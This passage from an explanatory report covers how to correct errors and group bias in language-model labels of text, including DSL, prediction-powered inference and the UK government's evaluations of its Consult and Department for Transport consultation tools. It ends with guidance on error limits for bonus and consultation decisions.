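1. Staff give every comment a known chance of selection, π, which must be above zero, and draw the sample.
2. People label the selected comments.
3. Staff train a second, simpler model to predict the human label from the language model's label and other facts, such as the district. They split the comments into five parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other four, so that no comment's own human label influences its prediction.
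4. Every comment gets a corrected value. For an unselected comment this is just the prediction, while for a selected one it is:

   prediction + (human label − prediction) / π

5. Staff average the corrected values, or use them as the outcome in a regression.

If the second model confidently predicts that a calm comment is angry, the prediction is 1 and the human label is 0. If the comment belongs to the group of 300, its π is 125/300 and its corrected value is 1 − 2.4 = −1.4. If it belongs to the 9,700, its π is 125/9,700 and its corrected value is 1 − 77.6 = −76.6. Neither value is meaningful as a label for that comment. The second is so large because only about one in 78 comments in that group is labelled, so each labelled comment has to represent about 78. Over many possible samples, the positive and negative values average out to the human label however bad the predictions are, and better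 predictions only reduce the scatter.

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* tested DSL on 18 text-labelling tasks and reported low bias, with confidence intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should. The original method applied only when the label was the outcome of a regression and the whole collection of texts was available at the start. According to *A Methodological Guide*, the published software can now also correct labels that serve as predictors, so the city could use it to study whether people who write angry letters wait longer for a decision. Neither DSL nor prediction-powered inference produces trustworthy labels for individual texts, so neither helps an employee whom a stance detector wrongly flags.

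### Correcting regressions by modelling the errors

*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) compares human labels with those from Perspective, a Google-owned tool that scores comments for toxicity, on 448,000 comments from news sites. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it mislabelled comments as toxic more often when the writer mentioned their race or ethnicity. In a regression of toxicity on likes and identity, likes had a small negative effect with Perspective's labels but no detectable effect with the human labels. When toxicity was used as a predictor instead, the regression detected a relationship between likes and identity only with the human labels.

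TeBlunthuis and colleagues point out that even random labelling errors can exaggerate an effect in a regression with several predictors or in a logistic regression. In a linear regression with one predictor, random errors can only weaken an effect. Many researchers assume this is true of labelling errors in general, so that any effect they find must be real. Of the 48 studies using trained classifiers that TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed, 85% reported a measure such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for labelling errors.

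They then compared four corrections on simulated data. The city's comparison of districts is an example of the hardest case they considered, because the label is the outcome and its errors are related to a predictor. Only their own method, maximum likelihood adjustment, worked in that case. It fits two models together, one for the relationship of interest and one for how the classifier's errors depend on the other variables. Multiple imputation, which repeatedly fills in the missing human labels with plausible values, failed in the hardest case but worked in the other three cases.

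The comparison did not include DSL or prediction-powered inference. Maximum likelihood adjustment can use a small labelled sample efficiently, but the analyst has to describe the model's errors correctly. If the model errs more on sarcastic comments and the analyst leaves sarcasm out of that description, the correction may be incomplete. DSL is the safer default because the analyst needs to know only how staff drew the sample, which a public agency can usually document.

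### Repeating the question without human labels

Statisticians have long used latent class models to estimate each reader's error rates from how a group of readers agree and disagree, without knowing the right answers. These models usually assume that, given the true label, readers make mistakes independently. Asking a language model the same question ten times is cheaper than paying ten people to label the text, but the model's repeated answers may not meet this assumption.

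Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this with 52,500 judgments from seven models on whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. In the half of the data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten judgments from one model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A model that misreads a text once will usually misread it again. Because the standard latent class model treats this consistency as evidence of accuracy, it underestimated the total error in all 42 settings, and its 95% intervals for the false positive rate never contained the value calculated from the human labels.

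Adding a term for the correlation helped a great deal. On the balanced material, the new intervals for prevalence and for the false positive rate contained the true value about 90% of the time. But the method depended on a wide gap between the true and false positive rates.

| Gap between TPR and FPR | Settings | Average error in estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80 points | 10 | 3 points |
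| 50 to 80 points | 13 | 5 points |
| 20 to 50 points | 5 | 12 points |
| Below 20 points | 14 | 34 points |

SpanEmo's gap is 55 points in district A and 20 in district B. These results come from checking answers, not reading emotions, so the gaps may be different sizes in emotion classification. Still, an institution that relied on such a method could easily get a good estimate for one group and a bad one for another.

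Where the gap was positive, having people label 10% of the items cut the average error in estimated prevalence from 12 points to 3. Zhang and Martinez chose those items so that the mix of right and wrong answers matched the full set. This requires already knowing which answers are right, so a random sample would help somewhat less.

### Keeping the model's probabilities

Asking the model for a probability instead of a yes or no is a cheaper improvement. Once staff apply a threshold, a comment with a 0.55 chance of being angry gets the same "angry" label as one with a 0.99 chance, although it is much more likely to be a false alarm. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) compared the two formats for GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B on classifying opinion in news sentences, hate speech and types of protest.

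Without human labels, probabilities gave more accurate regression results than yes-or-no labels in only five of nine comparisons. With human labels and a correction, they were more accurate in all nine. Compared with yes-or-no labels, they reduced the typical error by 3–21% with prediction-powered correction and by 0.6–4% with DSL. In the small samples Wang and Li highlight for news and protests, DSL with probabilities needed 6–12% fewer human labels for the same accuracy. For hate speech, it saved few or no labels with two of the three models. The probabilities don't have to be calibrated, because the human labels correct them.

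In the same experiment, adding a model to the human labels sometimes helped little or not at all. On hate speech and protests, prediction-powered correction with yes-or-no labels and no tuned λ did worse than the human labels alone for every model. DSL with probabilities beat the human labels alone in all nine comparisons, reducing the typical error on protests from 5.2 points to between 4.1 and 4.3. But the models' uncorrected labels did better still on protests, with errors of 3.4 to 4.1 points. When a model's bias is small, correcting it adds more error from noise than it removes from bias. An analyst can't know whether the bias is small without human labels, and on the news sentences Qwen3-32B's uncorrected probabilities were off by nearly 17 points.

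### When readers' groups disagree

All of these corrections aim at one reference label for each text, but several labels may be legitimate if the goal is to measure what readers perceive. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, propose perspective-driven inference, which estimates a separate average for each group of readers. These readers are the people who label the texts, not the people who wrote them.

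The method begins with a random batch of human labels. A simple model fitted to these labels then identifies the groups of readers whose judgments the language model predicts worst, and staff collect more labels from those groups. The final calculation weights each label according to its chance of selection, as in DSL.

The main test used 200 of 1,000 human judgments to correct GPT-5.2's ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were. For readers aged 50 and over, GPT-5.2's own ratings were wrong by 25 to 28 points, depending on the prompt, and were worst when the prompt told the model to answer as a person of that age. Ordinary prediction-powered inference with random sampling reduced the error to 5.6 points, and perspective-driven inference reduced it to 5.2, so nearly all of the improvement came from having human labels at all. Averaged over the three age groups, perspective-driven inference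 was less accurate than random sampling (an error of 6.0 points against 3.9), because it took the extra labels for one group from the others.

It can only help if the model's errors differ between groups of readers, and they often don't differ much. Mehrotra and colleagues checked three more datasets, on irony, sarcasm and hate speech, using gpt-oss-120b. None of 21 tests found a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. The largest gap was on sarcasm, where one prompt gave an error rate of 38% for Black readers and 23–30% for other groups. Some groups had only a few dozen judgments, so the tests could have missed real differences. The tests also didn't examine whether models make more errors on some groups' *writing*, which is the gap Dorn and colleagues measured for AAE.

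The sampling idea could still work for writers. The city could label a first random batch from each district, see where the model errs most, and spend the rest of its budget there. On simulated data, this approach had the clearest advantage when one group made up less than 10% of the total and the model's error rate for that group was more than 20 points higher.

### How often conclusions go wrong, and which remedies help

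In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of how models' labelling errors affect conclusions drawn from real text. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, including tasks on stance, tone and emotion, and had 18 models label the texts with several prompts each. The models ranged from one-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Gemma to GPT-4o. The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, once with the human labels and again with the labels from every model and prompt. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

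The strongest models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases, and the smallest in about 50%. This figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. For GPT-4o, the separate rates were:

- a false finding for 26% of the hypotheses with no real difference
- a missed finding for 32% of those with one
- a finding in the wrong direction for another 4% of those with one.

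Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 40% on average. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some tasks on ideology and framing. High accuracy was only partly reassuring, since one task had a configuration with an F1 of 0.93 that still led to a wrong conclusion half the time. Agreement among human labellers did not predict the risk.

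A dishonest analyst could also try different combinations of model and prompt until one gives the result they want. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the share was still 70%. An agency should therefore choose its model and prompt before it sees the results, and publish every combination it tried.

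The 31% figure needs careful interpretation. A result counts as wrong even if it only moves from just inside the usual significance threshold to just outside it, when the evidence has barely changed. Errors were most common near that threshold. The models are also older than the ones agencies can buy now, and stronger models did better throughout the study. However, the team removed texts on which the annotators disagreed, so the unfiltered collections would have been harder to label.

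Baumann and colleagues compared 21 remedies that differ in up to three choices. People can label a random sample, the texts on which the model is least confident, or texts that a second model flags as likely errors. The analyst can use the human labels alone, combine them with the model's labels, or combine them and apply a correction. If the analyst uses model labels, they can come from a randomly chosen model, GPT-4o, or the model that does best on the human labels.

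How the analyst used the human labels mattered most. Mixing them with model labels without correcting the errors produced false findings in 30–38% of cases, when the significance test should produce them in only 5%. Using 100 human labels alone lowered the rate to about 10%. DSL also reduced false findings a great deal. Confidence-driven inference, a related method that asks people to label more of the texts a model is likely to get wrong, lowered the rate to 5% with as few as 100 human labels.

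The corrected methods found fewer false differences, but they missed real ones up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mixture. The uncorrected analysis treats thousands of model labels as correct, so it finds more real differences along with many false ones. The human labels limit how certain a corrected analysis can be. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best balance of the two errors, with an overall risk of about 20%.

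In theory, a well-tuned correction should be at least as precise as human labels alone, but the theory describes large samples. In practice, a correction has to estimate the model's errors from the same few human labels it is meant to improve on. When the model is weak or the category is rare, that estimate can add more error than the model's labels remove. Wang and Li's results with newer models are more favourable, although the gains over human labels were still moderate.

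Which error is worse depends on the decision. If the city would send police to the angrier district, a false difference is worse, and the city should use a corrected estimate or the human labels alone. If the housing department is looking for an estate in distress, missing a real difference is worse because it could leave tenants without help. An uncorrected score might be useful to the department for deciding where staff should read more messages, but not for dividing the money.

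### Errors that the human labels share

Every correction in this section moves the model's figures towards the human labels, so if those labels are biased, the corrected figures will be too. Suppose the readers in the two-district example label A's comments correctly but mistake 10% of B's calm comments for angry ones, and so count 28% of B's comments as angry. The Rogan–Gladen correction, prediction-powered inference and DSL will all converge on 28% for B and 20% for A, and labelling more comments in the same way won't remove the error. Wang and Li acknowledge this limit, and Baumann and colleagues had to treat their human labels as free of error.

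An agency has to address this problem when it chooses the readers and rules, before anyone calculates a correction. For stance, it can also ask a random sample of writers what they meant and use their answers as the human labels. Some writers will not reply, so staff should compare the comments of those who did with the comments of those who didn't.

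## Reading the audits of government consultation tools

Outsiders can rarely check whether a public body has measured or corrected such errors. Two teams in the British government have published far more about the software they use on consultation responses than the CDC has about its stance tool. Both teams reported no evidence of bias and gave enough detail for readers to work out how much that finding covers.

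### How Consult works

The Incubator for AI (i.AI), a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built Consult to sort the written answers that people send to government consultations. According to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*, the tool has supported 38 live consultations across 10 departments. All central departments should be able to use it from 2027, subject to further testing.

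DSIT's *Consult*, a transparency record from May 2025, describes a language model (GPT-4o at the time) working in stages:

1. It adds background from the consultation document to the question that people answered.
2. It labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
3. It reads the responses in batches, grouped by that label, and lists the themes it finds.
4. It merges similar themes and rewords them neutrally. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, one theme might be "freedom of choice".
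5. It assigns each response whichever themes apply, which i.AI calls theme mapping.

DSIT calls the second step sentiment analysis, but it measures stance. The record suggests analysts could use it to see how many people agreed or disagreed with a policy change.

To test the tool, two policy advisers each labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior adviser's labels counted as correct. The model's agreement label matched the senior adviser's about 85% of the time, which DSIT describes as comparable to the two advisers. The record gives no breakdown by group. DSIT probably could not produce one, because it states that its historic consultation data contained no personal data.

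An 85% match leaves about 90 mistakes in 600 responses. If the tool labelled 45 supporters as opponents and 45 opponents as supporters, its totals would still be right. If all 90 mistakes were opponents labelled as supporters, it would overstate support by 15 percentage points. A tool would also score 85% if it were right 90% of the time for five-sixths of the writers and 60% of the time for the rest.

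Consult may no longer include this step. i.AI publishes the tool's code as a package, ThemeFinder, whose *API reference* lists five stages: generating themes, condensing them, refining them, mapping them to responses, and picking out responses that contain detailed evidence. None of these stages labels agreement, and by default the code batches responses in order rather than by stance. The package's download page, *ThemeFinder*, still lists sentiment analysis as the first stage. It is probably out of date, since it places the main function in a different file than the *API reference* does.

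A guide for developers, *Internal i.AI contributors to ThemeFinder*, mentions a separate test of the sentiment step, run on sensitive data that outsiders can't access. i.AI does not seem to have announced that it dropped the step, or published that test's results by group. A department that wants to report support and opposition should therefore ask which version it has, and whether the totals will come from a tick-box question or from a model's classification of the comments.

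### The Pathways to Work evaluation

In 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) consulted on reforms to health and disability benefits. i.AI tested Consult on the responses to help DWP decide whether to use it for the whole consultation, and published the results as *Consult Evaluation* (2025). The test covered only theme mapping. Across its two phases, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses.

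| Comparison | Responses | Identical themes | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One reviewer with another** | 17,000 | 65% | 0.710 |
| **Consult with one reviewer** | 70,738 | 73% | 0.816 |

i.AI calculated F1 for each response and then averaged. If a reviewer chose themes A and C and Consult chose only A, precision would be 1, recall 0.5 and F1 0.67. Because Consult agreed with a reviewer more closely than two reviewers agreed with each other, i.AI concluded that its mapping was at least as good as a human process.

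However, the reviewers saw each response with Consult's themes already ticked and changed the ones they disagreed with, so a reviewer who changed nothing would have given Consult a perfect score. People who start from someone else's answer tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring.

Anchoring also makes two reviewers agree more with each other, since both start from the same ticks, but it raises their agreement with Consult by more. A reviewer who accepts Consult's answer unchecked always agrees with Consult, but agrees with the other reviewer only if that person also ends up with Consult's answer. If each reviewer accepts some share of the answers unchecked, at random, and labels the rest as if the screen had been blank, the published figures of 73% and 65% would be consistent with very different tools.

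| Answers accepted unchecked | Consult's agreement with an independent reader | Agreement between two independent readers |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 73% | 65% |
| **One third** | 60% | 62% |
| **Half** | 46% | 68% |

Consult is better than a human reader in the top row, about as good in the middle row and much worse in the bottom row. The evaluation can't distinguish between these three cases. Reviewers took a median of 19 seconds per response and spent more time on longer ones, so many of them probably did read the responses. But even careful reviewers could have been influenced by the ticks beside each response.

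The two scores also come from different phases. Policy experts gave more feedback on the lists of themes between the phases, which may have made the later responses easier to map.

The reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498. i.AI took this to mean that reviewers include themes more readily than Consult does. If the reviewers were right, Consult misses themes about three times as often as it wrongly adds them. Of the 140 themes that appeared in at least 5% of responses to a question, only four moved more than two places in the ranking after the corrections. This suggests that the omissions matter little to a department that reports only the leading themes, although the corrected ranking started from Consult's own answers.

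#### Campaign responses

A campaign on another website also collected responses, including answers to a question about what losing PIP (Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit) would mean for people's lives. *Consult Evaluation* reports them separately. In the first phase, two reviewers checked 1,000 responses to each of three questions. Consult's F1 was about 0.46 against one reviewer and 0.42 against the other, and the reviewers' F1 against each other was only about 0.48. In the next phase, one reviewer checked 500 responses per question, and Consult's F1 was about 0.86.

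Better classification by Consult probably does not fully explain the rise in its score. The low agreement between reviewers suggests that they found the themes unclear or applied them differently. Experts may have improved the themes before the second phase, or the later reviewers may have accepted more of Consult's answers. The evaluation does not explain the rise, and because only one reviewer checked each response in the second phase, nobody could tell whether agreement between reviewers had also risen.

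i.AI called the results "sufficiently encouraging" and concluded that Consult matched, and might surpass, the usual agreement between people. That conclusion sets a score of 0.86 from one phase against a human score of 0.48 from the other. A second reviewer working without Consult's answers on a few hundred of the later responses would have given a fair comparison. Until someone does this, the campaign results show that the evaluation procedure can nearly double the score, so a reader shouldn't treat the 0.816 for the main consultation as a fixed property of the tool either.

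#### Results by disability status

The consultation form asked people whether they considered themselves to have a health condition or disability. i.AI compared Consult's results for each answer.

| Answer | Responses that reviewers changed | Average F1 | Responses that fit none of the themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes** | 27.0% | 0.819 | 4.41% |
| **No** | 27.6% | 0.815 | 4.39% |
| **Prefer not to say** | 25.8% | 0.808 | 5.80% |

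The first two rows are almost the same, and the samples are large enough that a big difference would probably have shown up. Anchoring would shrink a real gap, but if reviewers accepted a third of the answers unchecked in both groups, about two-thirds of the gap would still be visible. This is fairly good evidence that Consult did not assign themes much less accurately to responses from disabled people as a whole.

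Disabled people are a very mixed group, though. Someone with a learning disability or severe depression may write differently from someone with arthritis, and good results for many people with physical conditions could hide poor results for a smaller group. Equal F1 scores can also hide errors in opposite directions, as in the earlier example of groups A and B. i.AI published no results by ethnicity, first language, age or education, which are more closely related to the differences in writing that have caused errors in other studies.

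The last column is an indirect check on the themes, because reviewers used "None of the above" when a response raised a point that the list did not cover. They used it about a third more often for people who preferred not to state whether they had a disability. i.AI judged the difference too small to matter because Cramér's V, a measure of association, was 0.02, and 0.1 conventionally counts as small. But Cramér's V summarises the whole table, so a difference confined to a small group barely affects it. The gap is only 1.4 percentage points, but the responses marked "None of the above" are worth reading, especially because those who declined to say could include people who fear how DWP might use their answers.

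### The Department for Transport's tool

The Department for Transport developed its Consultation Analysis Tool with the Alan Turing Institute. The tool runs Google's Gemini models several times to propose themes. Officials revise the list after reading a sample of responses, and the tool then assigns themes to each response by a vote across further runs. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) is more informative than the Consult evaluation because it includes a blind test, in which people chose themes for each response without seeing the tool's answers.

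| Theme mapping | Responses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blind test, 11 questions** | 9,098 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| **Non-blind test, 7 questions** | 720 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Most of the difference is in precision. In the blind test, people had not chosen an average of 29% of the themes that the tool assigned to a response. In the non-blind test, where researchers saw the tool's themes and could remove them, the figure was 4%. Anchoring would produce this pattern, since people may leave a doubtful theme in place even if they would not have chosen it themselves. It may not explain the whole gap, because the two tests used different questions and reviewers, and officials had already revised the themes for the non-blind test.

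Two of the Department's researchers showed a similar effect without any software. When they separately labelled 50 responses to one question, their kappa was 0.77. For two other questions, one researcher labelled all the responses and the other reviewed a tenth of them, and the agreement score was 0.99. Those two questions may have been easier, and a tenth was only about 20 responses per question, but the difference is large.

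The quality of the human comparison also varied. For eight of the blind questions, the reference labels were majority votes among three crowd workers. The tool agreed with individual workers slightly more than they agreed with one another, but that is a low standard, because the workers' kappas with one another ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. On the question that the Department's researchers labelled separately, the tool's kappa with them was 0.60, well below their 0.77 with one another, though again on only 50 responses. Averages over the whole evaluation can't show whether the tool matches trained staff, because most of the labels came from crowd workers.

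Officials who publish totals from the tool need the blind figures. With precision of 0.71 and recall of 0.90, the tool assigned roughly a quarter more themes than people did. The Department for Transport gives its staff a confidence interval for each theme's share, but the interval accounts only for chance variation in who responded. For a theme found in 20% of 25,600 responses, about the average number per question in a consultation on driving-test bookings, it would extend only half a percentage point either way. Mislabelling could easily move the figure by more than that. The team also tried using the models' probabilities to show uncertainty, but the models assigned probabilities close to 1 to every label, including labels that reviewers judged wrong.

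#### The regression for demographic bias

The Department for Transport checked for bias using 3,612 responses to three questions, all from the blind test. About 1,200 people wrote them and reported their age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and main language. The team calculated the tool's F1 for each response, then fitted this regression:

F1 = constant + effects of the writer's characteristics + effect of the question + unexplained variation

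Respondents' characteristics explained almost none of the variation in accuracy (adjusted R² was 0.001). F1 was 0.03 higher for Asian respondents and for those of mixed ethnicity than for White respondents. Both differences were statistically significant, but they were small and did not appear consistently when the team analysed each question, or precision and recall, separately. With 15 comparisons in the model, one or two such results by chance are not surprising.

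The estimates for the groups most at risk are somewhat reassuring. F1 was 0.02 higher for Black respondents than for White respondents. It was 0.01 lower for people whose main language was not English, with a standard error of 0.02 (95% confidence interval about −0.05 to 0.03). A gap as large as those found for some emotion classifiers would probably have shown up. This is better evidence than the Consult comparison because the reference labels came from people who had not seen the tool's answers. It also covers far more characteristics.

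The main weakness is the sample, which came from Prolific, an online panel whose members are used to filling in surveys in English. Only seven respondents had no formal qualifications, seven belonged to minority gender categories and 11 were aged 70 or over, so the team could not analyse those groups. A person who writes to a ministry in their third language, or dictates a letter to a support worker, is unlikely to be on such a panel. Responses written in good standard English are also a poor test of whether a model misreads dialect, whatever the respondent's ethnicity.

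The Department for Transport also acknowledges that its reference labels could be biased. It hid the writers' characteristics from the labellers, but they could have guessed some of them from the language, and the regression can't detect any bias the labellers shared with the tool. The Department lists leaving demographic information out of the tool's prompts as a safeguard, but this doesn't remove the differences in how people write, which it expects to be the main source of bias.

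The single F1 score for each response also combines all the themes, of which there were about 22 per question. A tool could assign "cost" too readily to one group and "safety" too readily to another, yet the two groups could have the same average score. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2025) gives a reason to take this seriously. When models assigned interview passages to categories, their errors were related to the characteristics of the person interviewed, but, as the Department for Transport notes, the pattern was not consistent across demographic groups, categories and models.

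The inconsistency makes bias harder to rule out. One good audit would be informative about many tools if models always did worse on the same groups and the audit covered those groups. But if the direction of the bias depends on the category and the model, each published theme needs its own comparison, and finding no bias on three questions is weak evidence about a different consultation. For the same reason, Ashwin and colleagues' finding can't establish that either British tool is biased.

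### What neither team tested

Theme mapping is only part of what these tools do, and the evidence on the rest is much thinner.

| | Consult | Department for Transport's tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Assigning themes** | Non-blind test | Blind and non-blind tests |
| **Assigning themes, by group** | Disability status, non-blind | Six characteristics, blind, online panel |
| **Finding the themes** | Indirect check through "None of the above" | Found 75% of people's themes in a blind test |
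| **Finding the themes, by group** | Indirect check by disability status | Not tested |
| **Reading agreement or sentiment** | About 85% match on 600 responses | No separate score, but reports of misreadings |
| **Reading agreement or sentiment, by group** | Nothing published | Nothing published |

Users and reviewers of the Department for Transport's tool found that it had misread the sentiment of some responses. The Department doesn't report how many, or who had written them. Suppose a learner driver writes, "Brilliant, now my instructor can't book my test for me either." A tool that misses the sarcasm might assign the comment to a theme about support for stricter booking rules. Both tools' bias analyses would count that as one wrong theme, the same as confusing "cost" with "fees", even though it records an opponent of the rules as a supporter. One user asked the Department to tell reviewers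 about such weaknesses so they could look out for them.

Missing a theme can do more harm than assigning it wrongly, because no responses are counted under a concern that isn't on the list. In its blind test, the Department's tool found 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified. A second language model judged which themes matched. Officials then read a random sample of responses and add missing themes. In the Department's worked example, they read 120 of 5,000 responses, which should be enough to find every theme that appears in at least 5% of responses.

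A sample of responses can miss a minority's main concern. If a group writes 3% of the responses and half of those raise the same problem, the problem appears in 1.5% of all responses. A sample of 120 would contain about two of them on average, and none about one time in six. The Department's tool looks for rare but important points, which the team calls "golden insights", and reviewers of the live consultations changed few of them. But no one tested whether the tool finds them equally well for different groups.

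### A test that would settle the question

i.AI and the Department for Transport could answer most of these questions with one consultation, provided that its form has three parts: a tick-box question on whether people agree with the proposal, a space for them to explain why, and optional questions about ethnicity, main language, age, education and type of disability. The organisers would also need responses from people who write by letter or with someone's help, since an online panel leaves them out.

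To test how well the model identifies stance, staff would hide the writers' own tick-box answers from it, have it label each comment as agreeing or disagreeing, and compare its labels with those answers. For each group, they would report the share of opponents the model labelled as supporters and the share of supporters it labelled as opponents. If i.AI has dropped the agreement step, it should run this test on whatever prompt departments now use to count support, or tell departments to rely on the tick-box answers alone.

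For theme mapping, staff would draw a random sample of responses within each group, randomly assign reviewers to two sets, and give both sets the same responses. One set would see the tool's themes already ticked, and the other would see empty boxes. The difference between their results would measure anchoring directly, and the second set's results would give fair error rates for each group and theme.

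By the earlier sample-size calculation, about 700 usable responses per group would be enough to distinguish a 10% error rate from a 15% one, though rare themes would need more. With five groups and two reviewers in each of the two sets, that comes to 14,000 readings, compared with more than 100,000 in the Pathways to Work evaluation.

To find missing themes, staff would run the tool on each group's responses separately and have people from that group check which of the resulting themes are absent from the combined list. Neither team would need much new software, because the Department's tool can already extract themes separately for different types of respondent, and the *API reference* for Consult's package lists a setting that batches responses by any column, which could be the writer's main language.

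## Deciding whether the scores may be used

Suppose the ministry has run such a test and found that its model misses opposition more often in one group's letters than in another's. Whether the gap is too large depends on what happens to people when a label is wrong, so the ministry can't decide this from statistics alone. A five-point gap may do little harm in a tool used to choose which letter an official opens first, but a great deal in one used to decide who gets a bonus.

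### Setting the limit before the test

Before it sees any results, an institution should set the largest gap between groups that it will accept. Managers who have already paid for a product and then find a four-point gap will easily persuade themselves that the limit was always five. It helps to state the limit first as a consequence, such as a lost bonus or a wrong percentage in a report, and then work out which error rates would cause it.

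The model should pass only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within the limit. If the interval extends beyond the limit, staff can label more texts, but they should treat the model as having failed until they do. Otherwise a vendor's model could pass because the test was too small to reveal any gap.

| Decision | What the labels may do | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| **Full use** | Feed totals or decisions directly | The whole interval lies within the limit |
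| **Sorting only** | Set the order in which people read | People also read a random sample of the texts ranked last |
| **Use with correction** | Feed totals, after adjustment | Only totals matter, and people can label a random sample from each group |
| **No use** | Nothing | A wrong label harms an individual, and nobody can show that the gap is small enough |

### A call centre that pays bonuses

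A company wants a model to read transcripts of its workers' calls and label the calls in which the worker sounds hostile. Each worker takes 100 calls a month, and anyone with eight or more labelled calls loses that month's bonus. Suppose workers in groups A and B are truly hostile in 1% of their calls, and the model labels 80% of those calls.

| | FPR | Average labelled calls per month | Chance of losing the bonus |
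|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 2% | 2.8 | 0.7% |
| **Group B** | 5% | 5.8 | 22% |

The false positive rates differ by three percentage points, but workers in B lose the bonus about 30 times as often for the same conduct. The calculation treats errors on different calls as independent. But a model that misclassifies one worker's manner as hostile will probably do so repeatedly, so some workers in B could lose the bonus nearly every month.

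Suppose management and the union agree that, for the same conduct, the two groups' rates of losing the bonus should differ by no more than one percentage point. If A's FPR is 2%, B's can then be no higher than about 2.5%. Telling those rates apart would take about 13,800 non-hostile calls from each group, by the earlier sample-size formula. A test with 700 from each would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points even if it found no gap, which is three times the 0.5-point gap allowed. The company can't show at a reasonable cost that the model is fair enough for this purpose, so it shouldn't use the model to decide bonuses.

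It could still use the labels to suggest calls for trainers to hear. However, the model would send trainers about twice as many of B's calls, and trainers who hear more of a group's calls will find more real faults in them. Only calls chosen at random should therefore count towards a worker's appraisal.

### A consultation on disability payments

The ministry's online form asks people whether they support the proposal, so it needs the model only for letters and emails, of which it has about 10,000 from each of two groups. Officials will consider an exemption if opposition is at least five points higher in group B than in group A. They decide in advance that the published difference must have a margin of error of no more than three points. People then label 800 randomly chosen letters from each group, with these results:

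| | Opposed | TPR | FPR | Reported as opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 60% | 95% | 5% | 59% |
| **Group B** | 70% | 80% | 5% | 57.5% |

Opposition is ten points higher in group B, but the model's labels make it look 1.5 points lower. That error is far beyond the limit and would cause group B to lose its exemption, so full use of the scores is ruled out.

The scores can be used if they are corrected. With PPI++ and 800 labelled letters from each group, the estimated difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 2.9 points. With the human labels alone, the margin would be 4.6 points, and people would have to label about 2,000 letters from each group to bring it down to that of the corrected estimate.

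The ministry might also use the labels to put opponents' letters at the top of the pile. The letters of a fifth of B's opponents would then be further down, compared with a twentieth of A's. This is harmless if officials read every letter before they decide, but not if they run out of time first.

### Which errors to equalise

People who want a fair classifier may want different measures to be equal across groups. The argument for an equal FPR is strongest when a label leads to punishment, because workers who have done nothing wrong should face the same risk of being punished in every group. When a label brings help, as on a crisis line, an equal TPR matters more, because callers in danger should have the same chance of being noticed. In a consultation that reports only totals, no single label changes how anyone is treated, so the totals should be equally accurate for each group.

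A model usually can't satisfy all three. The error in a group's total is:

reported share − true share = (1 − prevalence) × FPR − prevalence × (1 − TPR)

The first term is the false alarms and the second is the misses. Suppose the true positive rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 10% for both groups, but anger is more common in group B.

| | Truly angry | Reported as angry | FPR that would make the total correct |
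|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 20% | 24% | 5% |
| **Group B** | 50% | 45% | 20% |

With equal error rates for both groups, the model overstates A's anger by four points and understates B's by five. For both totals to be correct with the same true positive rate, calm writers in B would have to be four times as likely as calm writers in A to be labelled angry.

An institution can often avoid this choice by using human labels to correct the totals, without changing the label on any individual letter. It could instead set a different threshold for each group, but staff would then need to know which group each writer belongs to, and two people who sent identical letters could get different labels. This unequal treatment may be unlawful.

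### What a human reviewer can catch

Vendors and lawyers often recommend human review as the main safeguard. In Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025), employment lawyers advise companies to keep a person involved throughout an appraisal. JPMorgan Chase lets managers use a chatbot to help write reviews, but its guidelines forbid using it to assign performance scores or decide promotions.

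A reviewer who reads one text can catch a mistake in that text's score. Someone who knows the benefits system will recognise the daughter's "Wonderful idea, minister" as sarcasm, and a manager may remember that a worker was shouting over a fire alarm. This protects individuals if the reviewer has time to read and doesn't just accept the model's answer, as people in the Consult evaluation may have done. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Bloomberg Government that companies probably buy AI review tools to save managers' time, which gives managers a reason not to read closely.

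Errors in totals are much harder to notice. Suppose officials read every letter that the model labelled as opposition, about 11,650 of them, and remove every false alarm. Reported opposition would fall to 57% in A and 56% in B, but the true figures are 60% and 70%. The officials would have read more than half the mail, and the comparison between A and B would still be almost as wrong as before, because most of the error is in letters that the model didn't label as opposition and the officials never opened.

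Officials could find the problem quickly by reading a sample of those unopened letters. About a third of B's letters in that pile come from opponents, compared with about 7% of A's. If officials read 60 from each group, they should expect to find about 20 opponents in B and four in A. They have to draw the letters at random. They also have to count the results by group, because an official who reads a mixed pile will see each error as an isolated mistake.

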